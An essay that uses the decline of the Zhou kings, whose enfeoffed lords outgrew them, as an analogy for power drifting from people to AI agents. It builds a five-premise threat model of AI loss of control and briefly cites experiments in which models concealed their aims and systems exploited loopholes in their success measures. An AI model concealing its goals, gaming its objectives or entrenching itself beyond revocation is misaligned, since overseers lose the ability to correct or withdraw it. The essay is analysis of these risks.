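# The Eastern Zhou Decline and AI Agents: When Delegates Outgrow the One Who Empowered Them

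## The Zhou kings, their lords and the question about AI agents

The Zhou dynasty reigned in ancient China from about 1045 BC to 256 BC, longer than any other Chinese dynasty, but its kings had little power for roughly the last five centuries. The founders had conquered more land than they could govern from one capital, so they made relatives and allies regional lords over the distant parts. Each lord ruled a territory and its people, and his heirs inherited his position. Historians call this practice enfeoffment (*fengjian* in Chinese). The arrangement held for generations, until the stronger lords, such as those of Qi and Jin, had more land and soldiers than the king. They still honoured him but decided most things for themselves.

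People are now giving AI systems tasks that can run for days, along with the passwords and money to carry them out. Few writers have asked directly whether power could drift from people to these systems, as it did from the Zhou kings to their lords. Niu's *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) comes closest, comparing AI systems with the chancellors and palace officials of imperial China. Those officials held power by controlling which reports reached the emperor and what the drafts in front of him proposed. Unlike them, the Zhou lords had territory and troops, but Niu's method still suits their case. Niu treats the historical record "as a mechanism template rather than as a moral fable", to find out how a ruler loses power and what the loss depends on.

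### Eight centuries in outline

The Zhou came from the Wei River valley in what is now Shaanxi province. The Shang, whom they conquered, had mostly let local groups govern themselves, but the Zhou put their own kin in charge. King Wu, who won the war, died soon afterwards, and his brother, the Duke of Zhou, helped the young heir rule. When royal princes stationed in the east rebelled, the duke crushed them and extended the system of regional states to hold the territory.

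The regional states obeyed the king for about a century, then began to quarrel with the court. In 771 BC a lord whose daughter the king had deposed as queen allied with the Quanrong, a people of the north-west. They sacked the western capital and killed the king. His successor's court settled further east at Luoyi, near modern Luoyang. Historians call the dynasty Western Zhou before this move and Eastern Zhou after it. They divide the Eastern Zhou into the Spring and Autumn period, when many lords fought and bargained under a nominal king, and the Warring States period, when a few large states conquered the rest.

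| Date (BC) | Event |
|---|---|
| c. 1045 | King Wu of Zhou defeats the Shang |
| c. 1042–978 | Kings Cheng and Kang found many of the regional states |
| c. 957 | King Zhao loses nearly half the royal armies on a southern campaign |
| 842 | An uprising drives King Li into exile |
| 771 | The western capital falls and King You dies |
| 770 | By the traditional date, King Ping's court moves east; the Spring and Autumn period begins |
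| 707 | The lord of Zheng defeats King Huan in battle |
| 667 | Duke Huan of Qi becomes the first hegemon, a lord who leads the others while acknowledging the king |
| 403 | The king recognises three noble families of Jin as lords of their own states |
| 344 | The lord of Wei takes the title of king, and others follow |
| 256 | The state of Qin removes King Nan, the last Zhou king |
| 221 | Qin completes its conquest of the other states |

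Some of these dates are conventions. Historians differ by a year over the date of the conquest, and they place the start of the Warring States period anywhere from 481 to 403 BC.

### Principals, delegates and AI agents

When a shop owner leaves a manager to run the shop, the owner is the *principal*, the person or body that hands over a task or power and should remain in charge. The manager is the *delegate*, whoever receives that task or power. Economists and lawyers call the delegate the "agent", which is easy to confuse with an AI agent.

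A manager who may reorder stock every week without telephoning the owner has *standing autonomy*: permission to act that lasts until the principal withdraws it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, places AI systems on a range of autonomy. The range starts with simple outsourcing to software and ends with systems that pursue any number of sub-goals without explicit checks and permissions. In this framework, delegation involves passing on authority and responsibility as well as dividing a job into pieces.

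Suppose the manager has won over the customers, and they would follow her to a new shop across the road. She then has an *independent base*, meaning revenue, force or followers that a delegate can use without the principal's continuing consent. The owner can end her standing autonomy with a phone call, but that would not win the customers back.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human involvement. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of an overseas holiday. A chatbot suggests destinations, whereas an AI agent would pick one to suit the traveller's tastes and budget, plan the route, book the flights and arrange the visa. Developers build such an agent around a language model, adding ways to break a large task into smaller ones, an external memory, and access to tools such as search engines or a user's payment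 credentials.

Kolt also discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. That one instruction can give the agent a great deal of unstated authority, because it leaves open which methods are off limits, when the agent must report back and whether it may hand work to other agents. Kolt notes that American agency law does not currently treat a computer program as an agent, only as an instrument of whoever uses it. The comparison with the Zhou requires only that someone hands over power and something then exercises it, whatever its legal status.

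### The argument in five premises

Anyone who expects AI agents to outgrow the people who empower them, as the Zhou lords outgrew their kings, has to accept five claims. These are reconstructed from the Zhou story and recent writing on delegation to AI.

1. The principal grants resources and authority that the delegate can use without asking.
2. The delegate's strength grows relative to the principal's.
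3. Their interests part.
4. By the time the principal wants the grant back, taking it back costs too much.
5. The principal therefore keeps the title and loses the power.

The fifth is the outcome of the other four, and early Zhou history has cases where the sequence stopped before reaching it. The princes who rebelled after King Wu's death held commands from the crown and had turned against the court, so premises 1 and 3 were true of them, but they lost because the royal side was still stronger. The Duke of Zhou had more power than the inexperienced boy king, but he used it to strengthen the boy's rule, so premise 3 was false of him. When King Huan marched against the lord of Zheng in 707 BC, he had neither greater strength nor the lord's loyalty, and he was defeated.

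Premise 2 concerns relative strength, so a delegate can satisfy it without growing stronger if the principal weakens. AI adds another route because, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out, the delegate can change after delegation. If a firm grants permissions to an AI agent in spring, a more capable model may be using the same permissions by autumn, after an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) adds, from research on political delegation, that a delegate with far more expertise than the principal can become difficult to monitor or override.

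Delegates' interests can diverge from their principal's without any ill will. Among the Zhou, family ties between kings and lords weakened with each generation. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI systems arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models concealed their aims. The more common problem is that designers specify an incomplete objective, or that a system scores well by exploiting a loophole in how the designers measure success.

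Premise 4 can be true in two ways. The delegate may fight, as the lord of Zheng did, or the principal may be unable to manage without the delegate. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* stresses the second, arguing that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and money already spent limit a government's freedom to revoke the delegation. After 771 BC the kings faced both problems, because they relied for protection on the lords they might have wished to curb. An AI agent could make premise 4 true in the second way while obeying every order. It doesn't help much that each task is easy to undo. A company can discard any draft an AI agent writes and still find, after some years, that nobody on its staff knows how to write one.

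The last premise needs a threshold, because every busy principal gives up some control. Niu's threshold is the point at which the right to decide (*auctoritas*) separates from the practical capacity to govern (*potestas*). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a much higher threshold for permanent human disempowerment. People must have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it; dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. The Zhou kings never recovered their old authority, so on a small scale they passed this higher threshold too. Premise 5 requires only Niu's threshold, and evidence that people have lost real control of some decision does not show that the loss is permanent.

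### What one case can show

Economists have studied delegation for half a century, but their models largely leave out what premises 2, 4 and 5 describe, which is a reason to look at Bronze Age kings as well. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed that research, consulted specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the delegate. Most models also assume that courts enforce agreements. And the models measure what a delegate extracts from the job, but not what the delegate does with the proceeds. If a worker buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, the standard measure does not count the loss. A king and his lords had no court above them, so the Zhou are a better match on that point than a modern firm is. Carlier and Davidson also suggest looking at kings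 whose protectors killed them.

They also offer a reason to doubt premise 4. If people could not hold AI agents to their terms, they argue, people would promptly notice and stop using the agents. This is plausible where failures are frequent and visible, but less so where the delegate performs well for years while withdrawing the delegation becomes harder, as happened under the Zhou.

Stories about kings can also mislead because the examples are selective, as an earlier exchange showed. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that child monarchs do worse, on average, when they choose more capable advisers. Armstrong (2019) replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* with a list of child rulers whose guardians or ministers overthrew them, including Edward V of England and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, who reigned for 36 days. Armstrong argued that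 delegates betray their principals when no institution is strong enough to punish them. A commenter objected that the list proves little because it leaves out child rulers whose advisers served them well. It would be more useful to know whether child rulers are overthrown more often than adult ones.

The objection is right, and it is even stronger against an argument from a single dynasty. Nobody can use the Zhou to estimate how likely rulers are to lose control after making hereditary grants without knowing how many others made such grants and kept control. Several regional lords in the Zhou world also became figageheads for their own ministers, but they lived under the same customs as the king, so their cases are hardly independent of his.

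One case can still show that something is possible, and a well-documented one can show what it depended on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, arguments from analogy vary widely in strength. In a strong one, engineers can work out the stresses in a planned structure by running water through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. The weakest make their conclusions only minimally plausible. The Zhou case starts near the weak end because no shared equation links a lord's army to a software agent's permissions. It becomes stronger only to the extent that AI agents share the conditions that mattered for the Zhou lords, such as an independent base.

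### How historians know about the Zhou

The best written evidence for the dynasty's first centuries is inscriptions on bronze ritual vessels. *How Do We Know about Early China* (Durrant, 2004) calls such writings "hard texts", because the original marks survive, and contrasts them with "soft texts", which passed through many copyists and editors. The bronze inscriptions date from the time they describe, but they are short and formulaic. Their owners recorded honours and left out failures, so the inscriptions are unlikely to show when a lord stopped obeying the king.

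Much of the Spring and Autumn story rests on a text that is not fully reliable, the *Zuozhuan*, a narrative of nearly 200,000 characters covering 722 to 468 BC. *Zuozhuan and Early Chinese Historiography* (Pines, Kern and Luraghi, 2024) dates the work of its compilers to the fifth or fourth century BC. They merged older local histories, and later editors made additions. Some of its prophecies rely on positions of Jupiter calculated after 375 or 365 BC, long after the events foretold. The Han historian Sima Qian drew on the *Zuozhuan* for his *Records* around 100 BC.

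Durrant judges it "neither wholly fictitious nor wholly reliable", and strongly didactic. Its typical hero is a wise minister who foresees disaster and whose ruler ignores him. This matters for premise 4, which depends on whether a king could have seen the danger while he was still strong enough to act. Writers who admired foresight and knew how events ended would tend to make the danger look more obvious than it was.

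Even the move east is disputed. According to the *Xinian*, a recently discovered bamboo manuscript, the lords first enthroned a rival king, and then there was no king for nine years before King Ping's accession. It dates the move to about 738 BC. It also says the lords first stopped attending court during those nine years, which would mean their absence did not begin as disobedience to a king. Historians disagree about how far to trust the manuscript.

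## What a Zhou lord was given

Bronze inscriptions are the most direct evidence of what a lord received. One of the most detailed is on the *Yihou Ze gui*, a food vessel from a cemetery in the lower Yangzi valley. *Inscriptional Records of the Western Zhou* (Eno 2012), a set of teaching translations, places it in the reign of King Kang (1005–978 BC). The king was touring the eastern lands that his father and grandfather had conquered. At the altar of a place called Yi, he told Ze, who was already lord of Qian, "Be now the Marquis of Yi." Most of the remaining text lists what came with the title.

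The *Zuozhuan* contains a similar but much later list for the state of Lu. During a dispute in 506 BC over which states had the senior ruling lines, Tuo, the chief priest of Wey, described what the founders of Lu, Wey and Jin had received some five centuries earlier. *Archaeology of the Lu City*, by Li, Fang and colleagues, quotes his account of the Lu grant to Boqin, a son of the Duke of Zhou.

| Part of the grant | Yi (bronze inscription) | Lu (*Zuozhuan*) |
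|---|---|---|
| Land | More than 300 parcels, and 35 settlements | Lands and fields at a site called the Ruins of Shaohao |
| People | The king's men at Yi, 1,050 retainers under seven officials from Zheng, and over 600 commoners | Six named lineages of the conquered Shang, with their branches and dependents |
| Arms and soldiers | 11 bows and 1,100 arrows | A chariot, a banner, a named bow, and the people of Shangyan as soldiers |
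| Ritual objects | Spiced spirits and a Shang ladle | Sacrificial vessels, regalia, and a jade half disk from the Xia, by tradition the dynasty before the Shang |
| Staff and records | The seven officials from Zheng | Priests, diviners, scribes, officials and statutory documents |

Some characters on the Yi vessel are illegible, and scholars disagree about how to read others. Eno reads "parcels of land" where Li and colleagues read "river valleys."

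Enfeoffment combined all these grants into one hereditary grant. Besides the territory and its inhabitants, the king often gave the lord groups of people from elsewhere. He also supplied the ritual objects the lord needed to perform sacrifices as head of a ruling house, and gave him soldiers to command. Ze held Qian before the king moved him, and he seems to have inherited it, since he dedicated his vessel to his father, the duke of Qian.

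Neither list mentions a right to tax or to judge, but a lord probably could not have governed without both. Fields and dependents were of little use to him unless he could take part of the harvest. The kings told the first lords of Lu and Wey to lead their people by Shang regulations, which implies that the lords enforced them.

Tuo describes the people in more detail than the land. He recalled that Wey received seven Shang lineages with their own trades, including potters, flag makers, bridle makers and knife smiths. Its lord could therefore get harness and blades without sending to the capital for them.

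Tuo was defending his own state's rank, and the compilers of the *Zuozhuan* worked later still, so some items on his lists may be embellishments. It is more certain that the grants took place. A bronze vessel that Eno assigns to King Cheng's reign records that the king attacked the Shang cities and then gave Wey to the lord of Kang, the founder Tuo named. Archaeologists have also found early cemeteries of the ruling families of Jin, Wey, Yan and Qi. However, excavations at Lu's capital have produced very little from the first Zhou settlers.

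The historian Li Feng describes the regional states as small replicas of the royal state, because their rulers had both civil and military authority and decided their own domestic and external policy. Premise 1 depends on that combination. Elder Maofu, a royal commander, led eight divisions to the eastern coast, but he rewarded his officers on the king's orders, and the inscription mentions no land from which he could have fed his men. A lord, by contrast, could collect grain, use it to feed soldiers, and have them protect the next harvest, all without the king's consent. He therefore had an independent base almost from the start, though it could be small. The groups counted at Yi total fewer than 2,000 men.

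### Duties and royal controls

In return, a lord owed the king troops, attendance at court and tribute. One inscription records a royal order to attack the eastern lands and praises the lord of Lu for his part in the campaign. Another describes a court visit by the lord of Xing, whom the king had just moved from Pu to Xing. The king shot a large bird from a boat on a ceremonial moat, and the lord, following in a boat with a red banner, killed it. A lord could also profit from attending court. The lord of Xing went home in a royal chariot with a battle-axe and two hundred households of servants.

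Historians know less about tribute. Li and colleagues list finished goods, raw materials and local produce. In *Territoriality and State Power*, a study of the Zhou south, Lei (2023) thinks a regular system of tribute or taxation probably existed, but finds the overall picture of Zhou finances vague.

The king's most forceful means of enforcing these duties was his army. Six corps were based at the western capital and eight at the eastern one, near modern Luoyang, and Lei concludes that the king controlled most of the realm's standing troops. Overseers (*jian*) helped him monitor how the lords ran their states. He could also move a lord, as he moved Ze to Yi and another lord to Xing. Both inscriptions present the move as an honour, so they do not show whether a king could move a lord who wanted to stay.

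Ritual gave the king a gentler form of control over the lords. Many of them shared his ancestors, and he presided over the sacrifices to those ancestors. *The Politics of Shang Ritual under the Zhou* describes how these ceremonies made the king the judge of everyone else's prestige. An inscription on a vessel from the cemetery of Jin's rulers records that, after one rite at the eastern capital, the king summoned his retainers and gave one of them clothing, a chariot with horses and thirty strings of cowrie shells. The recipient was probably Jin's first ruler, a younger brother of King Cheng. The inscription mentions no particular service, so his rank and presence seem to have been enough. Lords performed similar rites at home, which spread the king's standards into their own courts. The king's control through ritual was strongest while he and the lords were still brothers and cousins.

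Marriage extended the network to families outside the royal line. Khayutina (2014), in *Marital Alliances and Affinal Relatives*, studied bronzes whose owners identified themselves as in-laws of other houses. She argues that a marriage created lasting obligations between the men of both families, even over long distances. Some marriages linked lords to the king, but many linked regional states directly to one another, and Khayutina credits those with keeping the Zhou system stable when the king was weak. That stability helped the king, but lords who could rely on one another needed him less.

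Historians disagree about a further control, the confirmation of heirs. *Command and Commitment* (Grundmann 2018), a study of royal commands recorded in inscriptions, argues that these commands called on the recipient to decide to commit himself, rather than resting on authority the king already had over him. If a lordship rested on such a personal bond, the heir would naturally need a new command. Alternatively, the first grant may have founded a ruling family permanently, so that the heir succeeded by birth and a ceremony at court only acknowledged his succession. The priests and sacrificial vessels in the Lu grant fit this second reading, because they equipped a family line to continue.

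Whether heirs needed reappointment affects how revocable the grants were. If they did, the king could legally refuse an heir in any generation and take the state back, but he would still have needed enough force to remove a family that had its own soldiers.

### Why the kings gave so much away

The revolt after King Wu's death showed that royal kinsmen with eastern commands could turn on the court, but the kings kept creating lords, partly because the east was so far away. The capital lay near the western edge of the realm, with mountains between it and the eastern plain. *On the Periphery of a Great "Empire"* (Wu, 2013) calls Shandong, where Lu and Qi lay, the "Far East" of the Western Zhou state.

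An inscription about Ming Bao, another son of the Duke of Zhou, suggests how slowly royal business moved. The king ordered him to take charge of the officials at the eastern capital, and he arrived and issued his first orders there 59 days later. Eno thinks a royal messenger first had to travel to Lu to find him. A lord who faced a raid or a revolt could not wait weeks for instructions, so the king had to let him act without asking.

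The kings also had to hold land whose people they had only just conquered. Lu's task was to suppress the people of Shangyan, a local group once loyal to the Shang. Leaving such communities under their own leaders, as the Shang had mostly done, would have taken fewer resources, and the Zhou did this in much of the south. Lei counts fourteen southern states in the dynasty's first decades, most of them under families that predated the conquest, and suggests that the kings were saving resources. Where they wanted firmer control, they sent a lord with settlers and soldiers. Running this territory from the capital would presumably have taken much more, because the king would have had to supply the officials and garrisons himself.

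The grants did not look especially dangerous at first. A new lord lived among strangers, some of them recently defeated enemies, and might need the royal armies to survive, which gave him a strong reason to stay loyal. But the grant did not ensure that this need would last, and his heirs would keep the land and the soldiers even if they no longer needed the king.

### Office, fief and the word "feudalism"

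A lord's position differed from an office at the royal court, although one man could have both. The Duke of Zhou was the leading official at the capital and also had a claim to Lu, so he stayed at court while a son governed Lu for him. Ming Bao held an office at the eastern capital. It gave him authority over a long list of officials and even over regional lords, but the inscription mentions no land or population that came with it.

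Herrlee Creel, an American historian of early China, distinguished feudal vassals from bureaucratic officials by who had the initiative. A vassal, he wrote, may do anything in his domain that his ruler has not forbidden, while an official may do only what his post prescribes. By this test, a Zhou lord had standing autonomy over a whole territory, while Ming Bao had authority only for particular duties.

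The distinction may have been less tidy in practice. The archaeologist Lothar von Falkenhausen has argued that the royal government itself followed the ranking of aristocratic families. Li Feng's reply, *Method, Logic, and the Debate about Western Zhou Government* (2017), argues that the kings invented a bureaucracy to get round the limits kinship placed on them. If Li is right, the kings already knew another way to organise power, at least within the royal government.

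Creel's use of "feudal" is also contentious. Western scholars began applying the word to the Zhou in the 1930s, by analogy with medieval Europe. In the textbook European case, a vassal did homage to a lord and received a fief in return for service, and each had obligations to the other. The founder of a Zhou state was more often a relative of the king, sent to settle and garrison conquered land. Huang cites the scholar Feng Tianyu's distinction between the "lineage feudalism" of the Western Zhou and the "contract feudalism" of western Europe. Lei goes further and rejects the label, keeping the Chinese word *fengjian*.

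Grundmann's work complicates Feng's contrast, because a royal command that depends on the recipient's own commitment is somewhat like a contract, even when the recipient is the king's nephew.

In Chinese the dispute is harder to follow, because *fengjian* also became the usual translation of "feudalism". In the People's Republic it took on the Marxist meaning of a stage of society in which landowners exploit peasants. *The History of Chinese Feudal Society* defines feudalism by landownership and the relationship between landowners and farmers, and concludes that it became established under the Zhou. A historian who defines feudalism by the contract between lord and vassal could reject that conclusion without disputing any fact about Zhou farming. Premise 1 concerns what the lords could do with their land and soldiers, so it does not depend on whether the Zhou system counts as feudal.

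### Whether the lords were delegates

The Zhou story is about delegation only if the lords received their power from a king who was supposed to remain in charge. Li Feng thinks they did. He accepts that the regional states were self-sufficient, but treats their rulers as agents of the Zhou state and subordinates of the king. Lei likewise calls them the king's "local agents". The Yi inscription supports this reading, since in it the king gives an order, assigns the people and land, and receives Ze's thanks. The overseers and the royal campaigns also support it.

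One can also see the lords as kinsmen founding houses on land that the family had conquered together. On this view, the king headed the senior branch, and a lord owed him the deference expected of a junior branch. The grants also support this reading, since a king who wanted only a governor had little reason to equip him for an ancestral cult. Ze thanked the king for Yi but dedicated the vessel to his own father.

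Both descriptions can be true of the founders. A man who puts his son in charge of a distant branch of the family business, and promises it to the grandchildren, has given him both a job and an inheritance. The founder of Lu was a delegate in that he had orders to carry out and a king to answer to. The difficulty comes with his descendants, because an employer can end a job, but heirs tend to regard an inheritance as theirs. A later lord who refused to surrender his state could sincerely believe he was protecting his ancestors' altars, while the king saw him as a delegate who refused to return the state.

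Khayutina also questions whether every ruler in the Zhou world was subordinate to the king to the same degree. She is particularly sceptical about states that existed before the conquest or that arose later without a royal founder. Lei separates many of these from the enfeoffed states under Sima Qian's term *baofeng*, or "honorary entitlement". The king gave such a ruler a title and recognised his hold on the land and followers he already had. Premise 1 is false for these rulers because the king had not granted them their power.

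The southern state of E rebelled in the ninth century BC, during the reign of King Li, and came close to overthrowing the dynasty. But its rulers' strength did not begin with a royal grant. Their family went back to Shang times, and only later did they take the title of Border Defender and marry a daughter to a Zhou king. Their rebellion is therefore weaker evidence about delegation than the later independence of Qi and Jin, whose founders owed their states to the king.

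## How the lords became stronger than the king

For about a century after the conquest, most lords needed the royal armies, and later historians admired the reigns of Kings Cheng and Kang as a time of peace. In *Disorder and decline*, Li Feng (2006) dates the change to the century after King Mu's death in 918 BC, when royal control over the east kept weakening. King Xuan, who took the throne after King Li's exile, had some success, but Li thinks he only postponed the end.

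The lords grew stronger relative to the kings, as premise 2 describes, partly because they gained land and people, and partly because the kings lost armies, estates and finally their home territory. For the years before 771 BC, there is much better evidence of the kings' losses than of the lords' gains.

### Armies lost in the south and the west

The most sudden loss came in 957 BC. King Zhao had turned from the east to the middle Yangzi region, where he met strong resistance. He lost nearly half the royal armies in the Han River, equivalent to about six of the fourteen royal corps if all were at full strength, and died on the same campaign.

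The defeat ended the dynasty's expansion, so its kings no longer gained the conquered land and people they had used for the early grants. In the next reign, invaders from the Huai River region struck deep into Zhou territory, and the court began to concentrate on holding the territory it had.

From about this time the Xianyun, a people to the north-west, raided the Wei valley repeatedly and threatened the capital. Mountains cut the valley off from the eastern lords, so the royal army fought these wars largely alone. Troops guarding the capital could not also march against a disobedient lord a month or more away.

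King Xuan fought the Xianyun first. Once his generals pushed them back, his authority in the east recovered for about two decades. This suggests the lords' obedience still depended heavily on how much force the king could spare. If they had already stopped accepting him as king, victories on the far side of the realm should have made less difference.

The recovery ended in further defeats. In about 789 BC King Xuan lost an army from the southern states in a battle with the Jiang Rong, another western people. In a story from the fourth century BC, which Henry translates in *Tales From the Western Zhōu*, the king then ordered a census at a place called Taiyuan to raise new troops. An adviser, Zhong Shanfu, objected that a count would advertise how few subjects the king had left, and that lords withdraw their support from a ruler who reveals this.

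Henry is wary of the moral. King Xuan's reign of more than forty years hardly looks like a failure, but the dynasty fell so soon afterwards that storytellers had to give him fatal mistakes. The adviser's reasoning makes sense even if nobody said it at the time. Distant lords could not inspect the royal army, so they had to judge its strength from signs such as a lost battle or a hurried census.

### Estates given away and land beyond the king's reach

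Once the kings were no longer conquering new land, they had to reward their followers from the royal domain. The inscription on the *Da Ke ding*, a bronze cauldron usually dated to the ninth century BC, records that the king gave a court official named Ke fields at seven places. By then noble families treated land from the king as their own property. They divided it among their branches and transferred parcels to one another, sometimes to settle lawsuits.

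A gift of land like Ke's secured the recipient's loyalty for a time, but the king permanently lost the harvests from that land. The next official would expect a similar gift, and the king had less land left to give. These estates went mainly to families who served at court, so they did not make Qi or Jin any richer. But they weakened the king, which improved the relative position of every lord who kept his own land. Nobody can say how fast this happened, because no accounts of the royal revenue survive.

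Geography also limited the king's ability to replace the land he gave away. The Wei valley was fertile, but it had mountains to the south and west and drier country to the north, and his ancestors had already granted lords the land to the east. A lord on the edge of the Zhou world, however, could conquer or absorb weaker neighbours.

Lu's first ruler, Boqin, was already fighting such neighbours in the dynasty's early years. Sima Qian describes the war in his history of Lu's ruling house, *Lu Zhou Gong Shi Jia*, which the Chinese Text Project provides with an English translation. When the Huai Yi and Xu Rong peoples attacked, Boqin ordered the men of Lu's suburbs and outer districts to bring fodder, dried food and timber for building walls, and threatened severe punishment for anyone who fell short. He then defeated the Xu Rong and secured his state. The account mentions no royal troops or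 supplies.

The same history offers an explanation for why Qi outgrew Lu. Boqin took three years to report to his father, the Duke of Zhou, that his government in Lu was in order, because he had been changing local customs. The founder of Qi reported after five months, because he had simplified court ceremony and left local customs alone. The duke then predicted that Lu would one day serve Qi, reasoning that people move towards a government that is easy to live under.

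The prediction is too accurate to trust, but the explanation is plausible because a lord who attracted settlers gained farmers and soldiers without receiving anything from the king.

Lei quotes an old statement that the southern state of Chu had annexed every domain of the royal clan north of the Han River, but Chu did most of this after 770 BC. Qi and Jin also made most of their conquests after that date. So up to 771 BC, the king's losses probably changed the balance of power more than the lords' expansion did.

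### Cousins and in-laws

Sima Qian's genealogies show how distantly related the kings and lords became over time. Boqin of Lu was King Cheng's first cousin. King Xuan and Duke Wu, who ruled Lu about two centuries later, were fifth cousins four times removed. They still shared an ancestor, King Wen, and a set of sacrifices, but few people would go to war for such a distant relative.

As the lords' ties to the king weakened, the court seems to have tried harder to maintain them. Inscriptions from the middle and late Western Zhou mention Heaven's mandate more often than early ones do, and late inscriptions commonly name Kings Wen and Wu together as the men who received it. Lords who barely knew the living king could still honour the founders they shared with him.

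Kinship explains only part of the lords' disloyalty, however. King Wu's own brothers rebelled within a few years of his death, and in 771 BC the king's father-in-law, himself a lord, helped bring down the western capital. Close relatives had their own reasons to fight, because they or their grandsons might inherit the throne. Distant kinship made a lord less attached to the king, but the lord still needed troops to defy him.

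### The loss of the western domain

The quarrel of 771 BC was about the succession. King You had deposed his queen and replaced her son as heir with the son of Bao Si, a favourite. The queen's father, who ruled the state of Shen, joined with the state of Zeng and the Quanrong against the king. Li (2009), in *The fall of the Western Zhou*, sees the attack as in many respects the last phase of the long war with the Xianyun, to whom the Quanrong were probably related.

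Earlier kings had lost armies and rebuilt at least part of them from the Wei valley. King Ping had lost the valley, so he could not do the same. The Xianyun could have returned at any time, and Li thinks the king could not have maintained a court there, let alone governed from it. The move to Luoyi left him with the much smaller territory around the eastern capital.

The balance of power between king and lords therefore changed abruptly, although no lord had to grow stronger. According to Sima Qian's history of Lu, Qin first counted as one of the regional states at this time. Qin later took over the old royal homeland in the west.

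### The kings' attempts to discipline the lords

The kings did use force against lords while they still could.

| State | Date (BC) | What the king did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi | between 917 and 900 | King Gong destroyed the state | No recorded resistance |
| Qi | about 860 | King Yi killed Duke Ai, and royal troops attacked the state | The duke's family kept Qi and became enemies of the neighbouring state of Ji |
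| Lu | about 816 to 796 | King Xuan chose the heir, then attacked Lu after a rival overthrew him | Sima Qian reports widespread disobedience among the lords |

Mi was a small state near the royal heartland. In the story that Henry translates, three women of one family ran off with Lord Kang of Mi while he was attending the king on a journey to the Jing River. His mother urged him to give them to the king, arguing that a man of his rank could not safely enjoy such luxury. He kept them, and a year later the king destroyed Mi. Henry thinks the king did so because he was alarmed that a subordinate was living above his station.

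Qi was a larger target. *Shang and its Neighbors; W. Zhou Conquest*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the traditional account, in which King Yi boiled Qi's ruler, Duke Ai, in a cauldron. Later writers said that the lord of Ji had slandered the duke. A bronze inscription confirms a royal attack on Qi at about this time.

King Yi could still reach the ruler of a major state and kill him, so the episode is at least a mixed sign, though historians often take it as evidence that royal authority was failing. But the king's position was weak. An older relative had taken the throne ahead of him, and, according to Sima Qian, the lords had restored King Yi. The killing also gave other lords reason to fear that they might be next.

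The dispute with Lu is the best documented of the three. In about 816 BC Duke Wu of Lu brought two sons to court, and King Xuan liked the younger one, Xi, so much that he wanted to make him heir. Zhong Shanfu, the adviser in the census story, objected that if Lu accepted a younger son and other states copied it, people would learn to disregard seniority, on which the king's own orders relied. If Lu refused and the king punished it, he would be punishing it for following the crown's own rule. In the Chinese Text Project's translation, Zhong Shanfu concludes: "To punish is a mistake; to refrain from punishment is also a mistake."

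King Xuan went ahead. Duke Wu died that summer and Xi succeeded him. In Xi's ninth year, Boyu, the son of the brother Xi had displaced, killed him with the help of the people of Lu and took his place. Boyu ruled for eleven years, until the king attacked Lu in 796 BC and killed him. The king asked his advisers for a suitable member of the ducal family and installed another of Duke Wu's sons. Sima Qian adds that from then on many lords defied royal commands.

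The attack was a complete military success, but it may have lost the king support. He was enforcing a choice that many lords must have thought improper, since every one of them had an heir of his own to protect. But Sima Qian was writing some seven centuries later, and the order of events does not prove that the attack caused the lords' disobedience. King Xuan's defeat by the Jiang Rong, only about seven years after the attack, would have encouraged disobedience whatever had happened in Lu.

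The kings removed rulers in Qi and Lu but left the lordships in place. Lu's land, people and army passed to another member of the same family, so the next duke had the same independent base as the one the king had killed. A king abolished the state only in Mi. To abolish Lu, King Xuan would have had to garrison and govern a territory on the far side of the realm, which the grants had spared the kings from doing.

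### How much of the decline came from the grants

Several of the king's worst losses had little to do with enfeoffment. King Zhao could have lost half an army in the Han River even if salaried governors had run every eastern state. The Xianyun would presumably have raided the Wei valley under any system of government. Succession quarrels are common in hereditary monarchies, but this one would have been less dangerous if the queen's father had not commanded troops of his own.

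Invasion and bad judgement seem to have caused many of the kings' losses, which the grants then made hard to reverse. Most of the east's harvest went to the lords, so a king who had lost an army had to rebuild it mainly from the Wei valley and the land around Luoyi, and he was giving parts of that land away. If the eastern harvest had gone to him, King Zhao's defeat might have been a setback of one generation. This is an inference, and one objection is that a king who tried to tax the east directly might have lost it much sooner.

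Li (2009) writes in *The legacy of the Western Zhou* that the growth of the lords' regional states "deprived the Western Zhou state of its energy and resources", but he also credits this growth with preserving the Zhou world and the royal line. The Western Zhou lasted 274 years, about as long as the Ming dynasty, but the court survived at Luoyi for another 515 years. No other Chinese ruling house lasted as long.

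The lords who became stronger than the king also kept his dynasty alive. When invaders took the western capital, the east was full of states whose rulers shared the king's rites and, in many cases, his ancestors, so the court had somewhere to go and people with a reason to protect it. If every eastern official had depended on orders and pay from the Wei valley, the dynasty might have ended when the capital fell.

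Li calls the Western Zhou state a contradiction that "inevitably" brought about its own end. The evidence for the contradiction is stronger than the evidence that the end was inevitable. More than two centuries after the first grants, King Xuan restored his authority in the east for some twenty years, and nobody knows whether a luckier or more careful successor could have built on that recovery.

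### Why a lord could not promise to stay obedient

The kings might have done better to curb the lords early, or to agree on lasting terms with them. Political scientists call a similar difficulty between countries a commitment problem. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rulers who know roughly how a war would end should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how such a settlement can fail when one side is growing stronger and nobody can enforce the agreement.

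To put his model in Zhou terms, suppose a king and a lord divide the yearly harvest of a border district. The lord would win a fight this year with probability p₁, and from next year on with a higher probability, p₂. Once he is stronger, he will demand a larger share, up to the point where the king would rather fight than give more. He may promise now not to do this, but later he will gain by breaking the promise, and the king will have no good way to stop him.

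The king can see this coming. The most the lord can offer him today is the whole of this year's harvest. Even then, the king does better to attack at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

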